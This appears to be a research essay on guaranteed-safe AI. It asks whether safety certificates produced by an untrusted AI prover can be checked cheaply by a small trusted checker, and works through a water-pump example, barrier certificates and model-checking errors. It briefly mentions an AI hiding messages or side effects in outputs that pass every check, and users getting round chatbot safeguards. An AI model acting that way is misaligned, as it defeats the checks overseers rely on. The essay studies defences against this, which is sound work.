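# Whether guaranteed-safe AI can rely on cheap checking of safety certificates

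## How a guaranteed-safe system is meant to work, and where cheap checking enters

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Developers mathematically describe the part of the world the AI can affect and state which outcomes are acceptable. They let the AI act only if they have a proof that its behaviour stays within those limits, or breaks them with at most a small, known probability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and grouped several older research agendas under it. They want proofs mainly because tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

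*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design". In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, backs a programme on guaranteed-safe AI with £59 million, according to the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the programme's first plan, or thesis. In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, replaced it with a second, which moves money from training AI models to building verification tools.

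Proofs about complicated systems are hard to find, so the proposals have a powerful AI search for them. A small trusted program then checks what the AI finds, so nobody has to trust the AI itself. This works only if checking takes far less computation than searching, and if the people who depend on the answer have the resources to check it. It is not obvious that either condition holds for rich probabilistic models. This computational question is separate from whether the model matches the world and whether the specification captures what people want.

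### A network of pumps

The parts are easiest to see in a small example. A town draws its water through a network of n pumps, each of which is working, degraded or failed. Every hour, an AI decides which pump, if any, the maintenance crew should service. Working pumps degrade and degraded pumps fail at random, and a serviced pump usually returns to working order. The network fails in any hour when too few pumps are running to keep up the pressure. The town wants to know that the probability of a network failure within the next 24 hourly steps is below some limit, say one in 10,000.

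Ammann's thesis includes water operations among the possible applications. The example also comes in a range of sizes, as Dalrymple asked of a good test case, from almost trivial to one that would be a "game-changer" if anybody could handle it. The number of joint states, or combinations of the pumps' conditions, grows with the number of pumps. Each pump can be in one of three conditions, so three pumps have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint states, and twenty have 3 to the power of 20, about 3.5 billion.

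This kind of mathematical description is called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the states s′ that can come next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If it matters how long ago the crew last serviced a pump, the modeller has to include that in the state, which multiplies the number of states again.

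A policy, or controller, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It can be a simple instruction, such as "service the degraded pump with the lowest number", or a neural network with a billion parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues define policies formally, in a way that allows them to depend on everything the AI has observed and done so far and to choose at random among actions.

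The engineers can't always assign probabilities. They may know only that the town's demand for water lies within a certain range, and not how likely each value is. They can then put the range into the model without probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and a guarantee has to hold for every possibility in the range, including the worst. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it above all for people, whose behaviour nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The model allows each person a set of behaviours, and the proof must cover every combination. As they define it, a world model therefore returns, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A Markov decision process is the special case in which every set contains exactly one distribution.

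The 24 hours are the horizon, the length of time or number of steps that the guarantee covers. A long horizon makes the proof harder and also less informative, because errors in the model have more time to appear. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the second effect. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 98 per cent over 24 hourly steps and about 49 per cent over a month of hourly steps.

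### One certificate, from search to deployment

A guaranteed-safe system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the relevant part of the world. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much, a demand that pushes models towards the large and detailed. The safety specification is a formal statement of acceptable outcomes. Formally it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. For the pumps, the number is the probability of network failure and the condition reads:

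max Pr(the network fails within 24 hours, under policy π) ≤ 1/10,000

where the maximum runs over every pattern of demand that the model allows.

Specifications can require much more than this. A sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis sets the same limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI's control but would not have if the AI had done nothing. Evaluating it means comparing two runs of the world with the same chance events, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing.

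The third part is the verifier, which supplies the guarantee. The 2024 paper treats it as one component and ranks verifiers on a scale that includes some statistical estimates as well as proofs. Splitting the verifier into a prover and a checker makes it easier to see how much work a guarantee takes. The prover, an untrusted AI or program, searches for a certificate, and the checker, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects it. A certificate is data that lets the checker confirm that a policy or an action meets the specification in the world model.

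Suppose the town wants to put an AI in charge of maintenance. In Dalrymple's workflow, engineers and AI assistants first write the pump model and the specification, and people audit every change to either. A training process then produces a maintenance policy, favouring policies that are easy to verify. Next, the prover might look for a table with one row for each combination of joint state and hours left, where each row gives an upper limit on the probability that the network fails in the time remaining.

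The checker receives the model, the specification, the policy and the table. It confirms that every state in which the network has failed has a limit of 1. On every other line, it confirms that the limit is at least the average of the limits one hour later, weighted by the model's probabilities and calculated for the worst demand. If all lines pass, and the limits for the permitted starting states are no higher than one in 10,000, the policy meets the specification and the town can deploy it. If a line fails, the checker reports where, and the prover tries again or the training process changes the policy. After deployment, a monitor compares the pumps' actual behaviour with the model and hands over to a backup controller if they diverge.

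Nobody had to trust the prover. A faulty or even hostile prover can fail to deliver a certificate, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false one. The town does have to trust the model, the specification, the checker and the machine that runs the checker, which is why the proposals call for a small checker. People can also prove the checker itself correct. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) provides a formally verified checker for certificates about finite Markov decision processes.

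### Whole policies and single actions

The table just described certifies a whole policy. It covers every state the pumps could get into, so the checker runs only once, before deployment, when the result isn't urgent. A certificate can also cover a single action. For example, if the AI proposes at seven in the morning to take pump 2 out of service, the certificate has to show only that this step is acceptable given the state of the pumps at that moment.

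Dalrymple describes a version of this in which the verifier must confirm, before each action, that a backup controller could still very likely bring the system to safety afterwards. If the confirmation fails or comes too late, the backup controller takes over at once, and the previous step's certificate has already shown that it is very likely to succeed. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents in general, in which the agent attaches a short certificate to some or all of its proposed actions and a verifier checks it without repeating the agent's computation. Dalrymple and colleagues count both kinds of verification, in advance and at run time, as guaranteed safe AI.

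A certificate for one action covers fewer situations, but the reduction is smaller than it looks because many futures can follow from one action. After the crew takes pump 2 out of service, the other pumps can still degrade and fail in any order over the rest of the horizon, and the certificate has to account for all these possibilities. The checker also has limited time, and has to do a new check every hour.

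### The claim that checking is cheap

Dalrymple and colleagues make the claim most plainly in a footnote. They write that discovering an algorithm with a proof of compliance is much harder than verifying the proof, just as finding a needle in a haystack is much harder than verifying that it is a needle. Verifying the proof takes "just a few hundred lines of human-written code", and people need to understand only those lines, not the AI or the proof.

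This seems right about where trust has to lie, but it doesn't show that checking is feasible. Checking can take far less computation than an astronomically long search and still be beyond anyone's reach. The needle image also works only if the certificate is small enough to take in at one look, and a table with a line for each of 3.5 billion joint states is not.

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple takes the definition of a certificate from *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010). An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is correct. A certifying program also returns a witness w, and a checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

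Their first example uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured red and green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness, and the checker looks at each line once. If not, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because colours that alternate round such a loop must clash where it closes.

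In this example finding the witness is easy too. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, then goes over the lines once to look for clashes. The checker does about as much work as the program did. The user gains protection against bugs, which was the original purpose of certifying algorithms. So a problem can have certificates and a simple checker without checking being less work than finding. Somebody has to establish that difference separately for each kind of problem.

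Dalrymple's version of the definition requires the checking algorithm to be so simple that people can easily understand it and verify it by hand, but sets no condition on speed. The older literature covers speed separately from simplicity. McConnell and colleagues discuss the two under different headings, and say that a checker's running time "usually" grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of the program it checks. Mehlhorn's slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, list two properties of a checker: simple structure and a running time proportional to the size of its input.

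In the second thesis, Ammann states outright that the validity of a certificate can be checked "far more cheaply than it can be found", so that AI does the hard work of search "while the checker stays small and trusted". The sentence is about one kind of certificate, the neural certificate, which is a function represented by a trained neural network whose existence implies the property in question. Ammann turns to these because an explicit proof that, for example, a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be unattainable. ARIA's web page describes proof certificates in general as "efficiently checkable arguments".

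One of these sources gives a comparison and the length of a program, another gives a definition without a time limit, and a third asserts a large gap for a particular class of certificates. None of them gives a bound on checking time for the models intended for the programme, which may have continuous states and mix probability with nondeterminism. Critics have objected to the claim for this reason.

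### Why a small checker can run for a long time

A program's length determines how much somebody has to read and trust, but its running time depends on how often the machine carries out the instructions, and so on the input. A checker for the pump table can be a loop of a dozen lines that takes each state in turn, computes the weighted average and compares it with the limit. With three pumps, the loop runs 27 times for each hour of the horizon. With twenty pumps, the same program runs the loop about 3.5 billion times for each hour.

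The few hundred lines in the footnote refer to Metamath, a language for completely formal mathematical proofs whose rules are simple enough to allow very short verifiers. Checking is also fast. Metamath's entire main library takes one to ten seconds to check, according to the project page of *Metamath Zero*, a later language that drew on it. But the time depends on the verifier. In *Question about verifier speed*, a post on the Metamath forum, Bruder (2025) reported that a home-made verifier took about 30 seconds on the same library and an established one took about 5.

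This is good evidence that a tiny trusted program can check a large body of mathematics in seconds, but weaker evidence about safety certificates. People built that library theorem by theorem, and the effort this took limited its size. Human effort doesn't limit the output of a prover that lists bounds for billions of states, and the checker has to read that output.

### Four costs

To say that verification is cheap or expensive runs together four costs, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

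The first is the computation the prover uses to find a certificate, including failed attempts. This is a fairly minor concern in the proposals, because the search can run on untrusted machines, the town pays for it before deployment, and it should take less computation as AI improves.

The certificate's size also matters, because somebody has to store and send it. A larger certificate raises the minimum checking time if the checker reads all of it, but a short certificate can still take a long time to check. In the extreme case, the prover sends nothing, and the checker has to work out the failure probability from scratch.

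The needle comparison concerns the time and memory that the trusted program needs to process the model, the specification, the policy and the certificate together in a single check. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let companies or states with little trust in each other confirm that everyone keeps to agreed rules, and each of them would then have to run its own checker. If certificates cover single actions, the check has to be repeated at every step.

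Finally, certificates have to be renewed, which is easy to overlook. A certificate holds for one policy in one model over one horizon, and all three change. When the 24 hours are up, the same table can be used for the next day if it covers every state in which that day might begin. The risks still add up, so a limit of one in 10,000 a day allows as much as 3.65 per cent a year. If the certificate covered only this morning's state, the prover has to find another one tomorrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short horizons, partly because they make each verification easier. The system would shut down or enter a safe mode if the next verification did not succeed in time. They also expect that once good specifications and methods exist, verifying a new AI system will take much less effort than verifying the first one.

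The amount of work saved depends on how far a change spreads. Ammann wants proof-checking software to work incrementally, so that a new fact does not force it to recheck everything. Suppose the engineers find that pump 7, once degraded, fails more often than they thought. This changes what can happen next in every joint state in which pump 7 is degraded, a third of the total. If the old limits have enough slack, the checker needs to revisit only the table's lines for those states. If they do not, the prover has to raise them, then raise the limits of the states that lead to those states, and so on back through the table.

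## What critics and proponents have said about the cost

Most of the public argument about whether guaranteed-safe AI is computationally feasible took place in blog posts and their comments, where people rarely said which of these costs they meant. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the optimistic case in *Provably safe systems*, writing that mathematical proofs "are cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware", so people could require even an inscrutable AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe. The critics' doubts concern proofs about a large and uncertain part of the world.

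### The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis

Dalrymple, posting as davidad, named the computational assumption the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that became ARIA's programme. Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive analysis of a mathematical model to find out whether it has some property. The hypothesis is that developers could become able to train policies so that a formally verified model-checking algorithm can establish high-confidence bounds on their performance, relative to the world model and the safety requirements. Highly capable AI would guide the algorithm but could affect only its running time, not its correctness. The hypothesis also requires that this become possible soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. Dalrymple has since marked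 the draft as largely outdated.

The draft mentions branch-and-bound, an algorithm that AI could guide. The algorithm computes a bound on the risk over a whole range of possibilities at once. If the bound is too high to be useful, the algorithm splits the range and computes a bound for each part. An AI can suggest where to split, and a poor suggestion wastes time but can't make a bound false.

A reader of Dalrymple's later post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, who also knew the plan from the explainer "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment", did not believe the model checking was feasible "even in principle". The reader had in mind tools such as COOL-MC, which query a neural-network policy to build an explicit model of its behaviour and then analyse that model. In the reader's view, a rich world model would have too many states and actions for this. Developers could stop when their budget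 ran out, but some combinations of state and action would go unexamined. They could instead merge states into coarser ones, but the analysis would then depend entirely on how well they did so.

In a reply, Dalrymple called this "directionally correct" and conceded that verifying real-world systems involves reducing infinitely many states to finitely many, that AI would probably learn most of these reductions, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But a coarse model can still give a true bound. Dalrymple pointed to interval MDP abstraction, in which each transition between coarse states gets a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the pump model includes water pressure, which varies continuously, and the engineers divide it into ten bands. Pressures within a band may lead to failure with different probabilities, so the model records a range that covers them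 all, and the proof uses the highest probability of failure. The proof might then show that the network fails within 24 hours with a probability of at most 1 in 50, which would be true but useless to a town that wants 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple accepts this possibility and calls it "a flop rather than a foom", because a policy whose bound is too loose is never deployed, so the effort is wasted but there is no runaway AI.

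So bad merging could make the plan less useful but not less safe. Dalrymple was much more guarded about feasibility, which the reader had asked about: "I don't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well." Powerful AI heuristics would have to help search for a certificate, which could combine several types of argument instead of relying on one coarse model of everything. Dalrymple thought this would depend on a compositional framework, a way to build large world models out of smaller ones, and called that "the hard part". When another commenter doubted that the new mathematics would yield efficient enough algorithms in time, Dalrymple put the chance of the whole plan working in time at only about 30 per cent.

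The two sides were arguing mainly about the computation needed to find a certificate, which AI heuristics could reduce enormously. But heuristics can't make a certificate smaller than the smallest one that exists. If branch-and-bound has to end with a billion pieces even when every split is ideal, the checker has to confirm a billion bounds. Whether checking is practical therefore depends on the size of the smallest certificate for the intended models, given the types of argument the checker accepts, and on how long those arguments take to check. Complexity theory is relevant to this question, but neither side offered an estimate.

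In a footnote to the list, Dalrymple calls for a new certificate language with "a small and computationally efficient trusted core", and says that two existing proof languages, Agda and Metamath, lack this combination and sit at opposite extremes. This requires the checker to be fast, which the definition in ARIA's first thesis does not.

### Proofs about a model that is too expensive to run

One commenter on a post presenting the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues thought that checking proofs against the intended world model was likely to be unworkable, though the commenter was less confident about this than about the difficulty of building the model. The commenter argued that the harder a model is to run, the harder it is to check proofs about it. Detailed simulations usually take too much computation to run on many inputs, so the commenter was very sceptical about proving anything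 about what they predict. A defender of the proposals agreed that this was likely to be hard, "but not necessarily to the point of being unworkable". The defender wrote that engineers already do similar things for other software in complex settings, and that AI of roughly the current or next level might make it substantially easier.

Critics and proponents gave little more than impressions of how much work the checking itself takes. The commenter's rule of thumb seems unreliable in both directions. A program that starts at zero and adds two a trillion times takes a while to run, but two lines are enough to prove that it ends on an even number. Simulating one 24-hour history of the twenty pumps takes only 480 small updates, one per pump per hour, but the table of limits has 3.5 billion rows for every hour. It is more useful to ask whether the model has some regularity that makes a short proof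 possible, and a detailed simulation of a town or a human body may not have much.

The two also argued about how detailed the model has to be, which affects how much work every step takes. The defender said that it has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. The commenter replied that those variables can depend on arbitrary others, and argued that a program that predicts only the lower-case text of scientific papers is just as hard to build as one that predicts text in general. The commenter also doubted that erring on the side of caution would help much, because a model that can't tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw would have to forbid all code.

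The defender gave examples of safety proofs that need only a modest model. People can prove a cryptographic protocol unbreakable, under some assumptions, without modelling its users, and can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. A requirement that the AI never communicate outside a trusted channel might need an equally modest model. The commenter granted that such checks improve safety, but wanted an interesting case that conventional tools could not already handle. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, but conceded that even if such a model existed, nobody could currently use it for inference at scale. This concession is significant because the critics had this kind of rich model in mind. To make progress, someone would have to take one such specification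 and work out how many other variables the safety-relevant ones depend on, and how closely.

### Screening DNA

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a guarantee about the physical world needs sufficiently detailed and complete data on the starting conditions as well as a formal model. Dickson did not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, arguing that only a molecular simulation of an entire body could predict how virulent a sequence is. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, discussed the same example in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring these machines to prove their DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and quantum chemistry as well.

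Nora Ammann answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agreed that predicting exactly how often an infected person will cough would take impossible measurements and an impossible amount of computation, but argued that a guarantee needs to be accurate, not exact. To show that a virus can't infect humans, Ammann wrote, it is enough to model every pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no pair can bring about entry within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because its model allows for more than can actually happen.

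Checking proteins in pairs replaces one vast simulation with many small ones. If a virus had ten proteins and human cells displayed 5,000, there would be 50,000 pairs, a manageable number if each proof takes little computation. That count assumes that checking pairs is enough, but some viruses, including HIV, normally need two different human proteins to enter a cell. Checking every combination of one viral protein with two human ones would take about 125 million proofs. Whether Ammann's argument about the certificate's size and checking time holds depends on how many molecules have to be considered together and how much computation a proof about one such group takes.

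Omohundro gave Hatfield-Dodds a different answer. He said that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and for the machine to refuse all others, not for the machine to work out which DNA is safe. Looking up a sequence in a list takes little computation, and the remaining difficulty is to build hardware that nobody can tamper with. But this scheme leaves open whether proofs about biology are tractable, because the board assesses the sequences beforehand, by whatever means it has, and any new sequence has to wait for the board. The critics were attacking the prediction of biological harm, which Ammann defends and Omohundro's scheme avoids.

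### How strong a guarantee, and for how long

Dickson also accused proponents of promising a zero failure rate. Ammann replied that a guarantee can be an upper limit on a probability, as it is for the pumps. Some guarantees are weaker, such as a proof that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran long enough. Which types of proof are tractable depends on the setting.

In a reply under the article, Dickson guessed that for questions such as whether an AI will escape human control, a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would take nearly as much modelling and verification as one with close to 100 per cent. Dickson reasoned that both would need extremely detailed simulations of the AI and the physical world, and invited counterexamples.

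The permitted chance of failure is separate from the certainty of the proof. A proof that the pumps fail with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 is as certain, relative to the model, as a proof that they never fail. Dickson's point about effort still holds, though, because the pump table has the same number of rows whether the town's limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2. A looser limit saves work only if it lets the engineers use a coarser model, as with the bands of water pressure. The savings therefore depend on how quickly the certificate shrinks as the permitted risk rises, which may differ a lot from one system to another.

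The other complaint was that guarantees would at best cover short periods. Ammann called the achievable horizon an open question but thought that short guarantees could be very useful if the system has a safe mode or a backup controller to fall back on. Dickson treated a short horizon as a limit on what anyone can promise, while Ammann treated it as a setting that engineers can adjust. Ammann acknowledged that with a shorter horizon, each new certificate has to arrive sooner. The burden of renewal depends on how long it takes to find and check a certificate compared with the length of a step, which is an hour for the pumps but only 20 milliseconds for a controller that acts fifty times a second.

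Another of Ammann's replies would add to the work that certificates require. Some critics fear that a clever AI could hide messages or harmful side effects in a solution that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline to answer. For the pumps, the certificate would then have to show that the chosen maintenance policy meets the specification and that no other policy does. Many policies would probably meet the limit, so the town would also have to tighten the specification until only one qualified. Ammann suggests that developers could accept less rigour and just limit the AI's freedom to choose among solutions. Nobody in the exchange worked out how much either version would add to the certificate.

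### Neural networks, and a problem that moves

In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of AI models, the numbers set during training, "completely intractable to reason about". Even a very small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. The tools also can't simplify the problem by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because the conclusions would no longer apply to the program that actually runs.

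Ammann largely agrees, but says the guarantees concern the formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but none nearly as large as a large AI model. Omohundro also accepts that verifying the large models themselves is unlikely to be practical. The proposals instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and its actions. The AI can use any method to find a solution, but it must also supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper then checks the proof, "a simple and cheap operation".

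This is a good answer when the certificate covers a single action, because checking it doesn't require analyzing the AI itself. It is incomplete when the certificate covers a whole policy. If the policy is itself a neural network, the proof must establish what that network does in every situation that might arise. In a comment under the list, Dalrymple described the AI as providing a "much smaller policy network" than itself. How hard the certificate is to check then depends on how small that network can be while still doing the job.

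Hatfield-Dodds's broader complaint was that a world model, a specification and a verifier only shift the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound. The model's accuracy is a separate objection, but the usual way of handling doubts about it affects how much work verification takes. Engineers who are unsure of a model widen its ranges, which loosens the bound, and they may then need a finer and larger model to tighten it again. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be feasible and also tight enough to be useful. Dalrymple agrees that failing to achieve this would be a flop, but the two disagree about how likely that is.

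Hatfield-Dodds also pointed out that advocates have well-understood, closed domains in mind when they discuss feasibility, but current and near-future AI in general when they argue for the work's importance. Ammann does limit the scope to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. A tractable certificate for a grid would therefore support Ammann's position but would not answer Hatfield-Dodds's worry about AI outside such fields. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way. A demonstration would be more informative than further argument if its builders reported the certificate's size and checking time and how both grow with the system.

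### Systems designed for verification

Sceptics often bring up the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro replied in a comment under Dickson's article that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems that can be verified. He made the same point to Hatfield-Dodds about the complexity of the physical world, arguing that every engineering discipline has techniques for simplifying its problems enough to solve them. He gave the example of chip designers, who follow rules that provide strong guarantees of how their chips will behave.

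This is a fair reply to any argument from the worst case, because a result about the hardest models in a class is little guide to a model chosen because it was easy. But the size of the certificate then depends on how much freedom the engineers have to choose, and a commenter who favours proof-carrying code (programs that come with proofs of their own properties) objected on this ground. Such a program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. With some extrapolation from current techniques, it could come with a proof that it meets a complete description of its intended behaviour. It would be harder to prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the proof would have to cover the server's code too, and presumably no checker contains the code of every system on the internet.

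Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, which means rebuilding software, hardware and cryptography so that each comes with proofs. The commenter was thinking of harm to systems that nobody has rebuilt. How much design can reduce the work of checking depends on how much of what the AI can affect was built for verification or can be cut off from the rest. The town could buy pumps that fail independently of one another and choose a maintenance rule simple enough to analyse, which might make the certificate much smaller. The certificate would still have to cover whatever residents might do with their taps, because the town can't design their behaviour.

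## Certificates for finite probabilistic models, and what checking them costs

Researchers have measured how much computation it takes to check certificates for Markov decision processes that can be written out in full, as a list of states and the transitions between them. A certificate for such a model can consist of one number per state, and a short program can check it by going through the list once. The measurements come from probabilistic model checking, a field whose tools compute quantities such as the probability that a system fails. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on one of these tools, Storm, describes the usual procedure, in which the tool takes a precise description of a model and solves a set of equations for the probabilities. Normally the user gets an answer without a certificate.

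### One number per state

The table in the pump example had a row for each combination of joint state and hours left. A shorter certificate does without the hours. It consists of a function V, which gives each state a number, and a single constant c. It works under these conditions:

- V is at least 0 in every state and equal to 1 in every failed state.
- Once the system has failed, it stays failed.
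- From every state s, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(s) + c.

The condition that failure is permanent is a modelling choice, since a crew can repair real pumps. The town wants to know whether the network fails at any time during the 24 hours, so the model stops at the first failure.

Any V and c that meet these conditions prove that the system fails within T steps with probability at most V(start) + cT. To see why, let X(t) be the state after t steps. The limit on the rise of V holds in every state the system might be in at step t, so it also holds on average:

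E[V(X(t+1))] ≤ E[V(X(t))] + c

The average of V begins at V(start) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps

E[V(X(T))] ≤ V(start) + cT

If the system fails at any point during these T steps, it is still in a failed state at the end, where V is 1. If it does not fail, V is at least 0. The average of V at the end is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure, which gives

Pr(failure within T steps) ≤ E[V(X(T))] ≤ V(start) + cT

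Mathematicians call V a supermartingale if c is zero and a c-martingale if V may rise by c at each step. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the bound in this form. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to Kushner's work in 1967 and to *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, in which Steinhardt and Tedrake used it to bound the probability that a robot or similar system leaves a given region within a fixed time. Dalrymple's thesis lists two closely related types of certificate, barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales, among those that could be useful to ARIA's programme.

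V and c are a compressed version of the pump table and lose some of its accuracy. For a state s with k hours left, V(s) + ck is always a valid entry, so the checker could rebuild a whole table from them. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves a similar relation for a slightly more general certificate, which at every stage gives an upper bound on the failure probability that the exact calculation would produce.

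### The calculation for one pump

Suppose that a working pump degrades with probability 0.01 in each hour. A degraded pump fails with probability 0.05, returns to working order with probability 0.45 and otherwise stays degraded. The prover offers V = 0 for a working pump, 0.1 for a degraded one and 1 for a failed one, with c = 0.001. The checker works out three sums:

- Working: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the limit is 0 + 0.001.
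- Degraded: 0.45 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1, and the limit is 0.1 + 0.001.
- Failed: 1 × 1 = 1, and the limit is 1 + 0.001.

No sum exceeds its limit, so a pump that starts in working order fails within 24 hours with probability at most 0 + 24 × 0.001 = 0.024.

The exact probability comes from following the pump hour by hour. It starts in "working" with probability 1. Each hour, 1 per cent of the probability of "working" moves to "degraded", while 45 per cent of the probability of "degraded" moves back to "working" and 5 per cent moves to "failed". After 24 hours the probability of "failed" is 0.0214, so the certificate overstates the risk by about 12 per cent. Most of the excess comes from the roughly 2 per cent probability that the pump is degraded at hour 24 but has not failed, which V counts as a tenth of a failure.

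The bound rises linearly with time, so it gets looser over longer periods. After 1,000 hours (about six weeks), it reaches 1 and is useless, although the exact probability of failure is then about 0.63.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Suppose the engineers learn that in an hour of heavy demand, a degraded pump fails with probability 0.06 and stays degraded with probability 0.49. They don't know how often demand will be heavy, so they model the demand level as a nondeterministic choice. The checker then has to test the degraded state twice, once for each level of demand.

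The certificate above fails the new test, because 0.49 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.109, which is more than 0.101. The prover can repair it by raising V for a degraded pump to 0.12 and c to 0.0012. The new numbers pass all four tests and give a 24-hour bound of 0.0288.

A day has 2^24, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences of normal and heavy hours. One extra inequality covers them all, because the proof requires only a limit on how much V can rise in the next hour, whatever happens. It also covers an adversary who watches the pump and chooses the demand accordingly. The checker handles the AI's actions in the same way. If the guarantee must hold whatever the AI does, the checker tests one inequality for every action available in every state, but if it concerns one fixed policy, the checker tests only the actions that policy takes.

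### Checking V and finding it

A program that checks V in this way uses every transition once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions.

The prover has to find the V and c that satisfy the conditions and make V(start) + 24c as small as possible. All the conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown numbers, so this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in time that grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. For the single pump with normal demand, the best solution sets V to about 0.098 for a degraded pump and c to about 0.00098. This lowers the bound from 0.024 to 0.0235, and no certificate of this form can get closer to the exact 0.0214.

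The model checkers PRISM and Storm instead use value iteration by default, according to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). This method gives failed states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of the states that can come next, taking the worst action where there is a choice. Each sweep through the model takes about as much work as one check, so solving takes roughly the work of one check multiplied by the number of sweeps.

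Checking a certificate instead of computing the answer again can save a lot of computation. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, mentions a 41-state test model that needs 7 million sweeps to reach an accuracy of one in a million. Its creators designed it to converge very slowly, though, and the saving on ordinary models is much smaller. When a model has already been written out in full, both finding and checking a certificate take a manageable amount of work relative to the length of its description.

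### Why ordinary solvers can be wrong

Certificates are useful here mainly because solvers make mistakes, even on small models. One cause is stopping too early. When value iteration computes the probability that a system will ever fail, it approaches the answer from below and may never reach it. Tools usually stop when the values change by less than a chosen amount from one sweep to the next, but the values can still be far from the answer at that point.

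A pump that degrades with a probability of only one in a million per hour, but otherwise behaves like the one above, is certain to fail eventually, so its true failure probability is 1. With a stopping threshold of one in a million, value iteration stops after 17 sweeps and returns a failure probability of about 1.5 in a million for a working pump. A checker would reject the returned values as an upper bound because, for a working pump, the average value one step later is about one in ten million higher than the current value.

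Until about a decade ago, the standard value iteration in popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The usual remedy is interval iteration, which repeatedly tightens a lower and an upper bound on the true value and stops when they are close enough.

Rounding can still make the result wrong. Hartmanns tested three model checkers on a five-state model, checking whether the probability of reaching a certain state is at most one half. The true probability is one half plus 10⁻¹⁸, so the correct result is no. A computer's standard number format can't represent such a small difference from one half, so the probability is rounded to exactly 0.5. PRISM and Storm returned yes in their default settings, and Storm did so even when Hartmanns selected a sound algorithm. The third tool, mcsta, also returned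 yes when it used interval iteration. PRISM and Storm returned the correct result when they calculated with exact fractions. Hartmanns showed that interval iteration can also avoid the error by always rounding the lower values down and the upper values up, which adds almost no running time on processors with suitable instructions.

An error of 10⁻¹⁸ wouldn't matter to the town, but ordinary programming mistakes can cause larger errors and are hard to spot. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for one supposedly sound algorithm contains an omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 test models.

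### Farkas certificates and fixed-point certificates

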